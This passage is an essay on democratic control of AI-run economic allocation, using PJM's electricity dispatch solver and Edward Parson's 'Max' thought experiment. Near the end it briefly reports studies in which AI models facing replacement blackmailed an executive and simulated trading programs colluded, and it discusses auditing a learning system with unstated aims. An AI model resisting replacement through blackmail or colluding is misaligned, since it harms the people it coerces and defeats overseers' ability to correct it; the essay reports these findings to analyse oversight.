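Boettke and Candela's objection is the hardest to answer by building a better machine, but it applies only to an allocator that replaces markets altogether. An AI system could run Lange's procedure at great speed, or spend a public budget in an economy where most prices come from ordinary trade. In either case, it would get much of its knowledge from other people's choices. The knowledge problem therefore gives a parliament weaker grounds for refusing an AI allocator than it gave for refusing a planning ministry in 1945.

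Acemoglu's main worry is concentrated power. He argues that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible. Giving better information to a ruler whom nobody could remove would not have saved the victims.

Gmeiner and Harper also show why better calculation does not settle what the system's goal should be. An expensive cancer drug may give a dying patient two or three more months. If the objective function, the formula the system is built to maximise, counts lives preserved, the system will fund the drug, but if it counts health gained per unit of resources, the money will go to patients with better prospects. Someone has to choose the objective before the system can calculate anything. Gmeiner and Harper expect much of this choice to pass to programmers, who have discretion in translating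 a political decision into thresholds and constraints, while elected officials "bear accountability but may lack control".

Capable AI does undermine one of Hayek's reasons for the agreement problem, which was that no human mind could take in everybody's needs. A system might interview every adult in a country, help people form opinions on matters they had never considered, and keep track of all the answers. But it could not make the answers agree. In the majority cycle over 100 units, everyone knows exactly what each group wants, and every division still loses to another. An AI that picks a division anyway must apply some rule, such as equal shares or priority for the worst off, and a majority may reject the rule for the same reason it rejects the division.

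Agenda power is a more promising target. Hayek's planner could get 90 accepted because nobody else could produce a complete, workable alternative and members could not tell whether the parts they disliked were essential. A highly capable AI could make both tasks easy. An opposition party could ask for the same plan with more housing and less steel, and receive a coherent version with every dependent part adjusted. If a minister insisted that a certain power station was indispensable, members could have a system work out the plan without it and see what else changed. Searching for alternatives this way would also help with the gridlock among the three members, because if two of them prefer some compromise to no plan, a machine is more likely than a committee to find it.

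Rival plans pull the result back towards the median voter's 60 when the dispute is about an amount, but in disputes about shares they remove the proposer's monopoly that had prevented the cycle. Once anyone can draft a plan in an afternoon, every proposed division will meet a rival that beats it. Parliament would need a rule for ending the contest, perhaps a fixed number of rounds, and the party that drafts in the last round would gain some of the power that the planner lost.

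To draft a rival plan, an opposition would also need the same detailed data on the economy as the government's allocator, and its own system that neither the government nor the allocator's supplier could adjust. If only the allocator has the data, its forecast of what would go wrong under the opposition's plan will be difficult to challenge, and members will vote based on the allocator's description of the alternatives.

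## Electricity dispatch: a machine that allocates under public rules

In much of the United States, a computer program decides every five minutes which power stations run and how much each one produces. The program is a solver, which finds the cheapest answer to a mathematical problem that people have written out in full. It is not a highly capable AI, since it does not learn, cannot interpret a vague instruction and can do no other job. But its aim is public and exact, so nobody has to estimate its bias. That makes dispatch a good case for seeing how much control an accountable body has without that difficulty.

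PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, directs the high-voltage grid and runs the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM is the allocator in this case. It owns no power stations, but takes offers from their owners and tells them how much to produce.

### How the solver chooses

In 2005 Congress defined economic dispatch as running power stations "to produce energy at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers", within the limits of the plants and the lines. The Joint Board for the PJM/MISO Region's *Report on Security Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2006), which state and federal regulators wrote at Congress's request, used this definition and described two stages. The day before, the operator chooses which plants to start, allowing for how long each must run and how quickly it can change its output. On the day, the solver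 sets the output of the plants that are running. "Security-constrained" means that these outputs must also keep the grid within safe limits if a line or a power station fails.

PJM (2020) described the second stage in a filing to its regulator. One program calculates how much each plant should produce about ten minutes ahead, and another calculates prices every five minutes. At that time a human dispatcher still had to approve each solution before PJM used it, which gave staff some freedom to respond to sudden changes on the grid.

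A small example shows the calculation. Demand is 150 megawatts (MW). Plant A offers up to 100 MW at $20 for each megawatt-hour (MWh), and plant B offers up to 100 MW at $50. If a and b are the two outputs, the solver makes the hourly cost

20a + 50b

as small as possible, subject to a + b = 150 and to neither plant producing more than 100. It runs A at 100 and B at 50, at a cost of $4,500 an hour. One more megawatt of demand would have to come from B and would add $50, so the price is $50, and both plants receive it.

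A *shadow price* is how much the best achievable result changes when one limited resource grows by one unit. If A could produce one more megawatt, it would replace a megawatt from B and save $30 an hour, which is the shadow price of A's capacity. The market price is also a shadow price, for the requirement that supply equal demand. Lange's planning board would have searched for such prices by trial and error, but the solver calculates them along with the outputs.

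Now suppose A burns coal and a public body charges it $40 for the emissions from each megawatt-hour. A's cost rises to $60, above B's, and the order reverses.

| Per hour | No charge | $40 charge on A |
|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Output of B | 50 MW | 100 MW |
| Price per MWh | $50 | $60 |
| Buyers pay | $7,500 | $9,000 |
| Cost of generation, without the charge | $4,500 | $6,000 |
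| Public revenue from the charge | $0 | $2,000 |
| A's surplus | $3,000 | $0 |
| B's surplus | $0 | $1,000 |

A public body has halved A's output by setting one number, without any change to the software. Legislators can also work out the consequences before they vote. Buyers pay $1,500 more, but the public revenue would more than cover this if the government returned it to them. A charge of $25 would raise money from A's owner but leave A's emissions unchanged, because A would still be cheaper than B. The solver changes the order only if the charge exceeds $30.

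Power lines also limit dispatch. Suppose there is no emissions charge, all 150 MW of demand is in the east, next to B, and the line from A in the west can carry only 80 MW. A then produces 80 MW and B produces 70 MW. An extra megawatt of demand would cost $20 in the west, where A has capacity to spare, and $50 in the east; these costs are called *locational prices*. The $30 difference is the shadow price of the line, from which planners can see how much a little more capacity on the line would be worth in that hour.

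The real carbon charge in PJM's region is much weaker than the one in the example. Some states in the region make power stations buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), carbon costs made up $2.23, or 4.4%, of the average real-time price of $50.73 per MWh in 2025. A state that charges its own plants has limited influence over the result, because the solver can shift production to plants across the border that pay no carbon charge.

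The same report attributes $5.65 of the average price to "transmission constraint penalty factors". A penalty factor is the cost the solver assigns to exceeding a line's flow limit, so the solver exceeds the limit only when staying within it would cost more. Few voters are likely to have heard of this setting, but it added more than twice as much to the price as all the carbon charges combined. So even when a formula is public, elected bodies may not choose the numbers in it that most affect the result.

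### From a power station's offer to Congress

The solver minimises the cost of the offers, which may differ from what the plants cost to run. In the first example, A cannot meet demand alone, so B's owner could ask for $500 instead of $50, and the solver would accept the offer and set the price at $500. PJM tests for this kind of market power and can replace an owner's offer with one based on the plant's costs.

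PJM's rules are in its tariff, a public legal document that binds both the operator and the companies that trade through it. The tariff of NYISO, the New York grid operator, even contains the objective function, which requires the software that starts and stops plants to "minimize the total as-bid production costs" while meeting the need for reserves. To give its software a different objective, an operator would have to change the tariff, which requires the approval of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The president nominates FERC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, an operator can propose a change, which FERC accepts if it is "just and reasonable". Under section 206, FERC can find that existing rules fail this test and replace them. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026),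 FERC used this second power in June 2026, when it ordered six grid operators to defend their rules for data centres and other very large users or propose new ones, and all six filed proposals. Congress can change FERC's powers by amending the Act.

FERC also requires each market to have a monitor. PJM's is Monitoring Analytics, a separate company that reports to FERC, although PJM's board administers its contract. It checks the conduct of power companies and of PJM itself. According to its *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (2019), it also reviews the dispatch program's output. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, this is permanent police-patrol oversight by specialists who can see the offers that companies keep from one another.

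In 2019 the monitor asked PJM's members to review how the two programs worked together. The dispatch program calculated instructions for ten minutes ahead, but the pricing program applied the resulting prices immediately, so a plant's pay did not match the instructions it was following. PJM, the monitor and the members agreed on a correction. The members approved it with three objections, and PJM filed it with FERC in July 2020. Reaching that stage took more than a year, even with so little opposition.

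Software errors can also be expensive before anyone corrects them. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) describes an error in October 2025 in the market for regulation, in which plants make small, rapid adjustments to keep the grid in balance. PJM had just redesigned the market, and its software wrongly assumed that a plant providing regulation in one half-hour could not change its output in the next. The software therefore often dropped coal and gas plants after a single half-hour. Prices averaged $166 until PJM fixed the error on 23 October, and $77 for the rest of the month. The monitor could identify the exact assumption at fault because people had written the program's rules, and PJM could correct it without disturbing anything else.

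PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has no power to give orders. Since 2014 it has asked PJM to document how prices are calculated when customers who are paid to use less electricity set the price. The monitor gives this request a low priority, but PJM had still not adopted it in 2026. Nor had PJM adopted a more important request, first made in 2024, about how to treat plants that fail the market-power test. State officials have less information than the monitor. In 2006 some of the regulators on the joint board complained that they lacked the data to oversee dispatch at all.

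Elected governments can also intervene from outside. Under an agreement with Maryland's environment department, one unit at the state's H.A. Wagner plant may burn oil for only 438 hours a year. By August 2026, PJM estimated that the unit had no hours left. *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the US energy secretary used emergency powers to let PJM run the unit anyway, mainly in grid emergencies, and that PJM must report each such run on the next business day. The order relaxed one constraint without changing the solver, but it also overrode a state limit. PJM had requested the order because changing the state's plan would have taken too long.

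### The fight over capacity prices

Dispatch determines which existing plants run today. PJM also holds capacity auctions, which pay owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM forecasts the highest demand in that year, adds a reserve, and buys commitments to cover the total. The cost of capacity rose from $3.61 per MWh in 2024 to $13.09 in 2025. That rise accounts for about a third of the increase in the total wholesale price, which went from $55.52 to $82.67 per MWh.

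Data centres were a large part of the reason. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the monitor's estimate that data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions. Many of these centres did not yet exist, so households were paying more because of forecast demand. The monitor judged that the energy market was competitive in 2025 but that the capacity auctions were not. It wants large data centres to bring their own new generation.

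Governors have no vote in PJM, but they answer to voters who pay electricity bills. PJM agreed with the governors of all 13 states to put a cap and a floor on the auction price, with FERC's approval. In January 2026 the White House joined a coalition of governors in calling for an extension, and PJM's board granted it the next month, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Governor Moore Secures Win from PJM, Saving Marylanders from Billions on Electricity Bills*.

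In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that the latest auction had reached the cap of $325 per MW per day, at a total of $16.4 billion. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, cites PJM's simulation of the same auction without a cap, which gave a price of about $555 and a total of $29.7 billion. The governors had therefore reduced the total by up to $13.3 billion, although buyers with long-term contracts would have avoided part of the increase. The auction also left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability standard, which allows for one shortage in ten years. PJM pointed out that a cap does not create supply. A higher price would have given investors more reason to build, but new plants must also wait to connect to the grid, so much of the extra money would at first have gone to existing plants.

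Political pressure thus gave the governors some control over the price, but much less over the rules. The Daily Record's *Transparency and independence of PJM in focus as FERC mulls major reforms* (2026) explains that PJM's hundreds of members, including the owners of power stations and lines, vote on market rules, and that the board, which has the final decision, mostly deliberates in private. Members also elect the board, for three-year terms. PJM (2026) said in May that a committee of eight nominates the candidates. Five committee members represent the PJM members' five sectors and three are board members, one of whom chairs the committee without a vote, so the sectors' representatives cast five of the seven votes. At a FERC conference in July, a White House official said that the board should be able to make hard decisions "without fear of being fired after every board meeting".

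FERC's chair, Laura Swett, told the same conference that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis", and gave PJM and its members until the end of September to agree on reforms or have FERC impose them. *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) describes what followed. On 30 September the members considered three plans, one each from PJM's management, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the last. PJM told FERC that representatives of the states found it unsatisfactory. According to Willis, in *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians’ Hands on the Grid*, a blog post hostile to Pennsylvania's governor, the management's plan would have made members' votes advisory, lengthened board terms to nine years and put state appointees on the nominating committee. On 18 November the members voted to write their own version into PJM's rules. It gives states a larger voice, but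 Shapiro called it "self-serving".

Critics see this as capture by power companies, although generators cannot pass a rule on their own, because large electricity users are also members, each of the five sectors has equal weight, and a proposal needs a two-thirds vote. However, any two sectors that vote together can block a proposal, which leaves the existing rules in force. As in the agenda model, this fallback favours whoever is content with the existing rules. FERC's threat worked by making the fallback less certain, and the members responded with a plan that moved some way towards the states. Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance*, argues that the commission has the legal authority to go further by changing who may file proposals and adjusting the nominating committee.

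Making the board more independent would reduce the members' control over it but would not by itself give voters more. A manager with a nine-year term need not fear a governor either. Giving governors more power is also risky, because a price cap lowers bills before the next election, while the shortage it may worsen comes years later. Maryland voters have formal influence over PJM only through the president and the Senate, whom they elect on many other issues. Their governor is closer to them, but can only bargain, complain to FERC or threaten to pull the state out.

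By November the argument had moved to the demand forecast. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*, reports that state ratepayer advocates and the monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. If they succeeded, the same auction software would produce a different result. The dispute was over what data to use in the calculation and who should bear the cost. PJM's published rules gave elected officials specific choices to criticise on both questions, but did not give them a vote.

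### If a learning system replaced the solver

Dispatch is comparatively easy to control because it has one measurable goal, its formula is public, and others can recompute the result. If a different machine ran dispatch, meters would still record every megawatt-hour, and the grid's frequency would still drift within seconds when supply and demand did not match.

Recomputing the result could survive too, because checking an answer takes less work than finding it. In the first example, any dispatch that meets demand costs

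20a + 50(150 − a) = 7,500 − 30a

dollars an hour. Since A can produce at most 100 MW, no dispatch can cost less than $4,500, and an answer that costs $4,500 must be the best. The proof uses only the offers, the limits and A's shadow price of $30. It would be just as valid if a neural network had proposed the dispatch. Choosing which plants to start is harder to check, because a plant is either on or off, but there too an auditor can usually calculate how far an answer could be from the cheapest one.

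Without the public formula, however, the auditor has nothing to check the dispatch against. Suppose a learning system with unstated aims runs A at 90 MW and B at 60 MW, which costs $4,800. It may have detected early signs that the line from A is about to fail, or it may have learned to favour B's owner. As long as least cost remains the official objective, the operator has to explain the extra $300. But once the regulator accepts that the system uses criteria nobody has listed, the operator can defend any dispatch as a matter of judgement.

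The emissions charge would also become less dependable. With the solver, legislators can calculate that a charge below $30 changes nothing and that one above it halves A's output. A learning system might change A's output at $10 or not at all, and legislators would have to try the charge to find out. If PJM kept the solver running alongside the learning system, it could compare the two and switch back, if its staff still knew how to operate the grid with the solver.

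So far PJM uses AI in peripheral parts of this process, for example in a project with Google's Tapestry to speed up the studies that new plants need before they can connect. The capacity dispute suggests a more consequential use. PJM could keep the same solver, tariff and monitor but use a machine-learning system to forecast how many data centres will be built. Every later step could still be recomputed, but neither the governors nor the monitor could examine how the model produced a forecast that moves billions of dollars.

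## A thought experiment about an AI that runs the economy

PJM's solver handles one good for one aim, which Congress wrote down. In *Max*, Edward Parson (2020), who teaches environmental law at UCLA, asked whether an AI could do a similar job for everything a country makes and sells. He imagined a system, also called Max, with unlimited computing power, so that it could solve any clearly stated optimisation problem. This assumption let him set aside the old debate over whether a planner could do the calculations and ask what would still be difficult.

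Max is a perfect calculator that remains under human control and need not be generally intelligent. Parson does not assume that it has unlimited data, because data cost money to collect, people may misreport them, and some are private. He assumes that people still choose what to buy, partly because he values that freedom and partly because Max learns what they want from their choices. Goods remain scarce, so there is still money. Fewer people work than today, but many still do, mostly in firms.

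*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) challenges the assumption of unlimited computation by presenting a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every possible economy and policy objective, whether some allocation achieves the objective. Taken literally, this rules out a planner that can answer every question. But software has a similar limit. No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs do. A planner has to deal with only one economy, and it can be useful if it improves on existing prices, even if it doesn't find the best possible ones.

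### Quantities, prices or corrections

In the first version, Quantity Max, the system works like an old-fashioned planning ministry. Each firm receives its workers, materials and capital on a schedule, along with a production quota. Because computation is unlimited, all the quantities match. Parson still rejected this version, because managers have information that Max lacks and interests of their own. A manager who receives leather for 1,000 pairs of shoes can make the shoes thinner and sell the leftover leather. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, gives the example of a factory with an order for 100 loaves of bread, which has a strong incentive to skimp on quality. When planners write more detailed instructions, factories find more sophisticated ways to cheat. Parson also objected to the loss of liberty, since Quantity Max compels firms to produce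 and might compel people to work.

McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, considers an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. The objection about managers would apply there only if the AI systems that ran the firms had aims of their own. McAllester asks whether such an economy would be centrally planned at all, and points to Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet economist who developed linear programming. Kantorovich is also generally credited with showing that competing agents who respond to prices achieve the most efficient production, so there may be a case for prices even without human managers.

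Price Max sets the price of everything, including wages, and lets firms decide how to respond. Managers can shop around for materials, improve their methods and keep enough of the profit to make the effort worthwhile, whereas in Lange's scheme the state would have taxed away the whole surplus. Workers can refuse a job, so this version also intrudes less on liberty, although the state has to suppress black markets. The main difficulty is that, to find the right prices, Max needs data on what resources exist, what firms could do with them and what consumers would prefer. Parson thought sensors and company accounts could already supply much of this data, but he called it the weakest link in his argument. Even if Max found the right prices, most of them would be the same as market prices.

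Parson therefore preferred a third version, which lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then corrects it. He called it Pigovian Max, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm third parties. Suppose a farmer and a shop agree on 40 euros for a bag of fertiliser, and Max estimates that the run-off will do 12 euros of damage to a river. The farmer pays 52 euros, 12 of which go to the treasury. If a vaccination costs 30 euros and gives other people protection worth 20, the patient pays 10 and the treasury pays 20. Buyers would see the correction before committing. Max would also adjust prices to remove monopolies' excess profits, so firms would have little reason to seek market power.

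Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, a direct reply to Parson, objects that property, prices and profit generate the information an economy needs. This is Hayek's knowledge problem again, and it counts against Price Max. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* also argues that even a superintelligence needs prices. Pigovian Max keeps property, prices and profit, so these objections apply mainly to its corrections. For example, a clean river has no market price, so Max would have to estimate its value from scientific evidence, surveys and people's behaviour. Parson was confident that Max would do this better than governments do now, which is a lower standard than getting every value right.

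The corrections also invite cheating. A clinic and its patients could collect the subsidy for vaccinations that never took place. Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that planning by AI is impossible because the planner would have to predict how other AI systems behave, including how they predict one another. That claim is too strong for a system that only corrects prices, because it can wait and see what people do. But firms with capable AI of their own would keep searching for profitable gaps in Max's rules, and Max would sometimes have to check a market price by estimating it independently, as Price Max does.

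The three versions also leave a parliament in different positions if it wants to stop the system.

| Version | Who sets prices | What is left after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Max | Nobody, until goods reach the shops | Firms without orders or supplies |
| Price Max | Max | Firms without current prices to guide them |
| Pigovian Max | Buyers and sellers, then Max corrects | Market prices without the corrections |

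In the agenda model, a bad fallback let the proposer move policy far from what the median voter wanted. Pigovian Max has the mildest fallback, so a parliament could credibly threaten to switch it off. That threat would become less credible if the treasury came to depend on the revenue, or whole industries came to depend on the subsidies.

In a recent simulation, a more ambitious planner outperformed two kinds of market, but Fernández Salguero (2026) concludes that the results do not establish that planning is superior. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* models an economy with 150 industries and combines eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution, into a score where lower is better. The planner averaged 0.10 and the markets 0.31 and 0.27, and the planner won under every set of weights tried. If that held in real economies, voters with very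 different values could all agree on planning. But Fernández Salguero explains that the model favours the planner. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm under the market, and the model fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. Voters who worry that planning threatens their rights therefore could not affect the result by giving rights more weight.

### A separate price for each buyer

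Parson left open whether Max would apply one correction to a whole class of goods or calculate a new one for each sale. Separate corrections would allow a new kind of tax. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 euros for a bicycle and the seller would accept 60. The sale creates a surplus of 40 euros, and Max could take 15 of it with both still willing to trade. An ordinary tax of 15 euros on every bicycle would prevent all sales with a surplus below 15. Max could avoid losing those sales by taking less when the surplus is small, such as 2 euros from a surplus of 5. It could also charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, reducing inequality a little with each transaction.

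To do this, Max has to know the most each person would pay for each thing, and people would have good reason to hide it. Parson worried more about where the practice might lead. If Max may tax a firm for making its workers miserable, somebody will propose taxing people who behave badly outside work. He imagined a planner who wanted to tax grumpy people, people with secret vices and followers of unpopular religions. He wrote that it would be a small step to reward docility or obedience to the current government. A majority could do all this through prices, without banning anything.

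A parliament could forbid it by requiring the same correction for the same product, whoever buys it. That would satisfy part of Hayek's demand for general rules, and it would let customers compare what they pay. Max would lose the new kind of tax, and with it the power to reduce inequality sale by sale, but the state could still reduce inequality through income tax and benefits.

### Four numbers for a legislature

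Somebody has to decide what Max should aim at, and one option is to leave this to the AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares this to a benevolent dictatorship and argues that a model's good character is "never a substitute for our democratic process". In Max's case, Parson similarly thought that defining social welfare is a political task that people have to carry out through a democratic process.

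A cautious Max could correct for pollution and monopoly and divide any surplus by a fixed rule, without ever comparing one person's welfare with another's. To favour the poor or weigh the present against the future, it would need an explicit objective function. Parson divided the problem into measuring each person's welfare and adding the results together. For the first part, he proposed a personal AI assistant that would learn what its owner wants on reflection, such as to drink less or save more, and pass on only what Max needs. For the second, he suggested that four numbers might be enough: an aversion to inequality, a discount rate for future benefits, an aversion to risk, and a weight for non-economic goods such as a healthy environment.

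Economists often express aversion to inequality with a number ε. If y is a person's income, that person contributes

y^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

to total welfare, or the logarithm of y when ε is 1. In plainer terms, an extra euro for someone with half your income counts 2^ε times as much as an extra euro for you. If ε is 0 it counts the same, and if ε is 1 it counts double.

Suppose Max can bring about incomes of 100 and 20 for two people, or of 60 and 40. With ε at 0, it chooses the first, because 120 is more than 100. With ε at 1, it adds the logarithms of the incomes, getting 7.60 for the first and 7.78 for the second, so it chooses the second. Max has the same information and skill in both cases. The choice changes when ε is just under 0.7.

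The discount rate has an equally large effect. Suppose the coal plant's emissions from each megawatt-hour do $100 of harm in fifty years' time. At a discount rate of 1%, Max will charge the plant 100/1.01^50, or about $61, for that harm today, but at 4% it will charge only about $14. In the dispatch example, the plant lost its place only if the charge exceeded $30 per megawatt-hour, so Max will halve the plant's output at the lower rate and leave it unchanged at the higher one.

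Aversion to risk matters when results are uncertain. Suppose one policy gives everyone an income of 50, while another gives everyone either 100 or 20 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 60, but a planner that adds the logarithms of incomes treats it as equivalent to a guaranteed income of about 45, so it chooses the first. The fourth number sets how much production a society will give up for other things. If a factory would add goods worth 10 million euros a year and destroy a wetland that people value at 8 million, Max allows the factory at a weight of 1 but not at 1.5, because the wetland then counts as 12 million. Parson expected this number to be the main control on the total size of the economy.

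He thought the four numbers were simple enough for several democratic processes to set. A legislature could enact and periodically revise them, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could choose them. An expert agency could also set them, following general aims from the legislature. These options differ in accountability. A jury has time to study the consequences, but voters cannot dismiss it, so the system is accountable only if the legislature can overrule the jury. An election gives every voter a say, but on many issues at once. Legislators are the easiest to hold responsible because they vote on the record and can lose their seats.

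The proposal also partly solves Hayek's agreement problem. As in Lange's scheme, consumers settle most of the detailed ranking through their purchases. The four remaining questions are about amounts, which a majority can decide without going round in a cycle. Groups that cannot agree on how to divide 100 units of steel might still reach a stable decision on a discount rate.

### Whether setting the numbers gives control

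That stability depends on voters treating the four questions separately, but the numbers interact. Suppose incomes grow by 2% a year, making people 2.7 times as rich in fifty years as they are today. A system designed to reduce inequality then gives less weight to harm suffered by those richer people. The table shows the charge on the coal plant's emissions, assuming as before that they do $100 of harm in fifty years and that it takes a $30 charge to change the plant's output.

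| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Charge at a 1% discount rate | Charge at a 4% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $61 | $14 |
| 1 | $23 | $5 |
| 2 | $8 | $2 |

Only one of the six combinations reduces the plant's output. A majority that votes for more equality and a low discount rate, perhaps because it cares about both the poor and the climate, would get a charge that doesn't reduce output. Concern for equality could also raise the charge. If Max expected the harm to fall on people with half of today's average income, raising ε from 0 to 1 would double the charge from $61 to about $122. Whether concern for equality raises or lowers the charge would depend on a forecast of who will be harmed, which is not among the four numbers.

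Before a vote, legislators could ask an AI what each setting would do to fuel prices, wages and the incomes of particular groups, and reject any whose results they disliked. They would understand the consequences better than most legislators do when they vote on a tax law today. But as with rival plans, they would need a second system with the same data to check Max's forecasts.

Turning the numbers into prices requires many other technical choices, including how to measure welfare, which harms to count, how to estimate them and how quickly to phase in a change. If the specialists estimated the harm from the coal plant at $45 instead of $100, the charge at a 1% discount rate with ε at 0 would be $27, and the plant would run as before. One technical estimate could undo the effect of the legislature's choice of a low discount rate. PJM's penalty factors, which added more to the price of electricity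 than all the carbon charges did, show that this can happen even with a public formula. Parson conceded that it is "a long way from these high-level decisions to Max's actual operations".

In a note, Parson also called the four numbers a "stark constriction" of democratic control over the economy. Legislatures now decide thousands of details, from farm subsidies to the tax on diesel. If they kept these powers, they could correct results they disliked, but each correction would interfere with Max's calculations. Parson allowed the state to go on using ordinary regulation alongside Max. A parliament would need it, because if Max's prices drove industry out of a region, the members from that region would want to do more than propose a different value of ε.

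The four numbers therefore give a parliament real but incomplete power to set the system's goals. It can change the numbers by an ordinary vote, and with Pigovian Max it can stop the system at a tolerable cost. Parliament would find it harder to see what the system does, especially if each buyer pays a different price. Shoppers who cannot compare prices with their neighbours do not know whether they have anything to complain about, so fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, would fail.

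### Capture of the objective

Max would reduce the rewards of lobbying for favours in particular markets, but it would create a much larger reward for influencing its objective. Parson wrote that the process of defining that objective would be an opportunity for rent-seeking (the pursuit of income through influence instead of production) "that overwhelms all others". If Max corrected 1 trillion euros of sales a year, someone who shifted prices in their favour by 0.01% would gain 100 million euros a year. A household that spends 2,000 euros a month would lose 20 cents a month and would not notice. The public might also assume the result was neutral because a machine had calculated it.

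Parson's main safeguard was to restrict the political agenda to the four numbers. A steel company can lobby for a clause that favours steel, but it gains little from a small change in risk aversion. This protects the legislature's decision quite well but does less for the technical steps, where lobbyists would have more reason to focus once the legislature had nothing specific to offer them. A company could pay for research that found its emissions less harmful, or offer jobs to the people who maintain the estimates.

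His other safeguards address those steps. He called for as much transparency as possible in how people design, train and operate Max, and for procedures that let anyone it harms obtain an explanation, an independent review and compensation. Transparency works better for a formula than for a system that learns its estimates from data. Complaint procedures work for a factory that closes because of a new charge, but not for a household that loses 20 cents. To catch small shifts across many sales, an outside body would have to recalculate a random sample of Max's corrections from the original data, much as PJM's monitor reviews the dispatch program. Companies would have reason to capture that body too, but they would then have to corrupt two institutions instead of one.

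All this assumes that Max pursues the objective it receives. Robson and Tosi doubt that an AI would be a neutral planner. They cite simulated stock markets in which trading programs colluded, and tests in which AI models facing replacement tried to blackmail an executive 80–90% of the time. These results do not show that a price-correcting system would do the same, but Parson's assumption of perfect calculation does not rule it out. A modern AI acquires its aims through training, and its developers cannot simply write the four numbers into it as they could into PJM's solver. It would be safer to keep the objective in a conventional program and use AI only to supply the estimates, which outsiders could check one by one. Robson and Tosi also warn that people who promise AI planning may be serving their own interests, a risk that exists even before anyone builds a system.

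### Voting on plans and projects instead

Several recent proposals would also let voters choose the goals of an AI-assisted economy but reject a single formula. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to planning and suggest in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task, might remove the computational obstacle to it. AI tools would then draw up a range of policies that meet everyone's needs within environmental limits, and citizens would debate them and decide by direct democracy.

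O'Neill and colleagues want such systems to satisfice instead of optimise, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for one person can make up for any loss to another. With ε at 0, for example, incomes of 200 and 1 beat incomes of 100 and 100. A minimum income of 30 would rule out both that result and the earlier choice of 100 and 20. Voters can understand a minimum more easily than a value of ε. But if many plans meet all the minimums, or none do, someone still has to choose. If the AI decides which plans citizens see, it has agenda power, so parties and citizens' groups would need to be able to add their own plans.

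The economic historian Aaron Benanav would have people vote on investments. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, he argues that people rarely know in advance how many values they hold or how to rank them, so a method that starts by assigning each value a weight gives too much power to the experts who define the weights. Under his plan, firms would still trade in markets but would not control investment. Each sector would have an investment board, where elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public would sit with technical experts and choose between rival projects. A shared database, the Data Matrix, would forecast each project's effects but would not make the decisions. In his example, a school district asks for an AI teaching system that would cost 20 to 30 million points out of an education budget of 100 million, and the board has to decide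 which other projects should give way.

Benanav was replying to the writer Evgeny Morozov, who had criticised his plan in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. Morozov argues that people form their values partly by using a technology, so no assembly can settle those values in advance. Nobody voted to make chatbots part of daily life, and people are working out what they think about machine-written essays while they use them. He would give cities, cooperatives and social movements the means to try out many kinds of AI. In The Ideas Letter's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, he complains that Benanav explains how values shape economic outcomes but not how outcomes shape values. Benanav answers that his boards would revise their priorities as they saw results, and that Morozov has no method for dividing scarce computing power and energy among the experiments.

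Parson's plan partly answers Morozov too, because a legislature could revise the four numbers as opinions changed. It answers Benanav less well, because voters can see what they would get and give up by choosing a teaching system, but not by choosing a discount rate. Setting only four numbers avoids the majority cycles that arose when groups divided 100 units of steel, but a board that had to divide 100 million points among rival groups would face them again. The boards would also make far more decisions than a legislature that set four numbers, and few voters could follow them all.

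The objective of McAllester's automated economy is to maximise production valued at the prices people are willing to pay. This objective involves a political choice of weights, though it may not seem to, because it counts every euro equally, whoever spends it. That amounts to setting ε at 0, and it gives people with more money more influence over what the economy produces. Since nobody would earn a wage, that influence would depend on who owned the machines or received public payments. McAllester also asks whether an automated pursuit of this objective would remain aligned with human interests as the economy changed.

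### Three routes to adoption

Parson described three ways a country might come to have a system like Max. The most direct is to adopt the whole system through its legislature or a constitutional process. But voters would want evidence that Max worked, and gathering it would take years of development and testing, which somebody would first have to approve. Firms that profit from pollution or monopoly would fight it throughout. Parson thought this route very unlikely without a severe economic crisis. In a crisis, an elected body would still make the decision, but it would do so in a hurry and without a trial, when it was least able to check what it was accepting.

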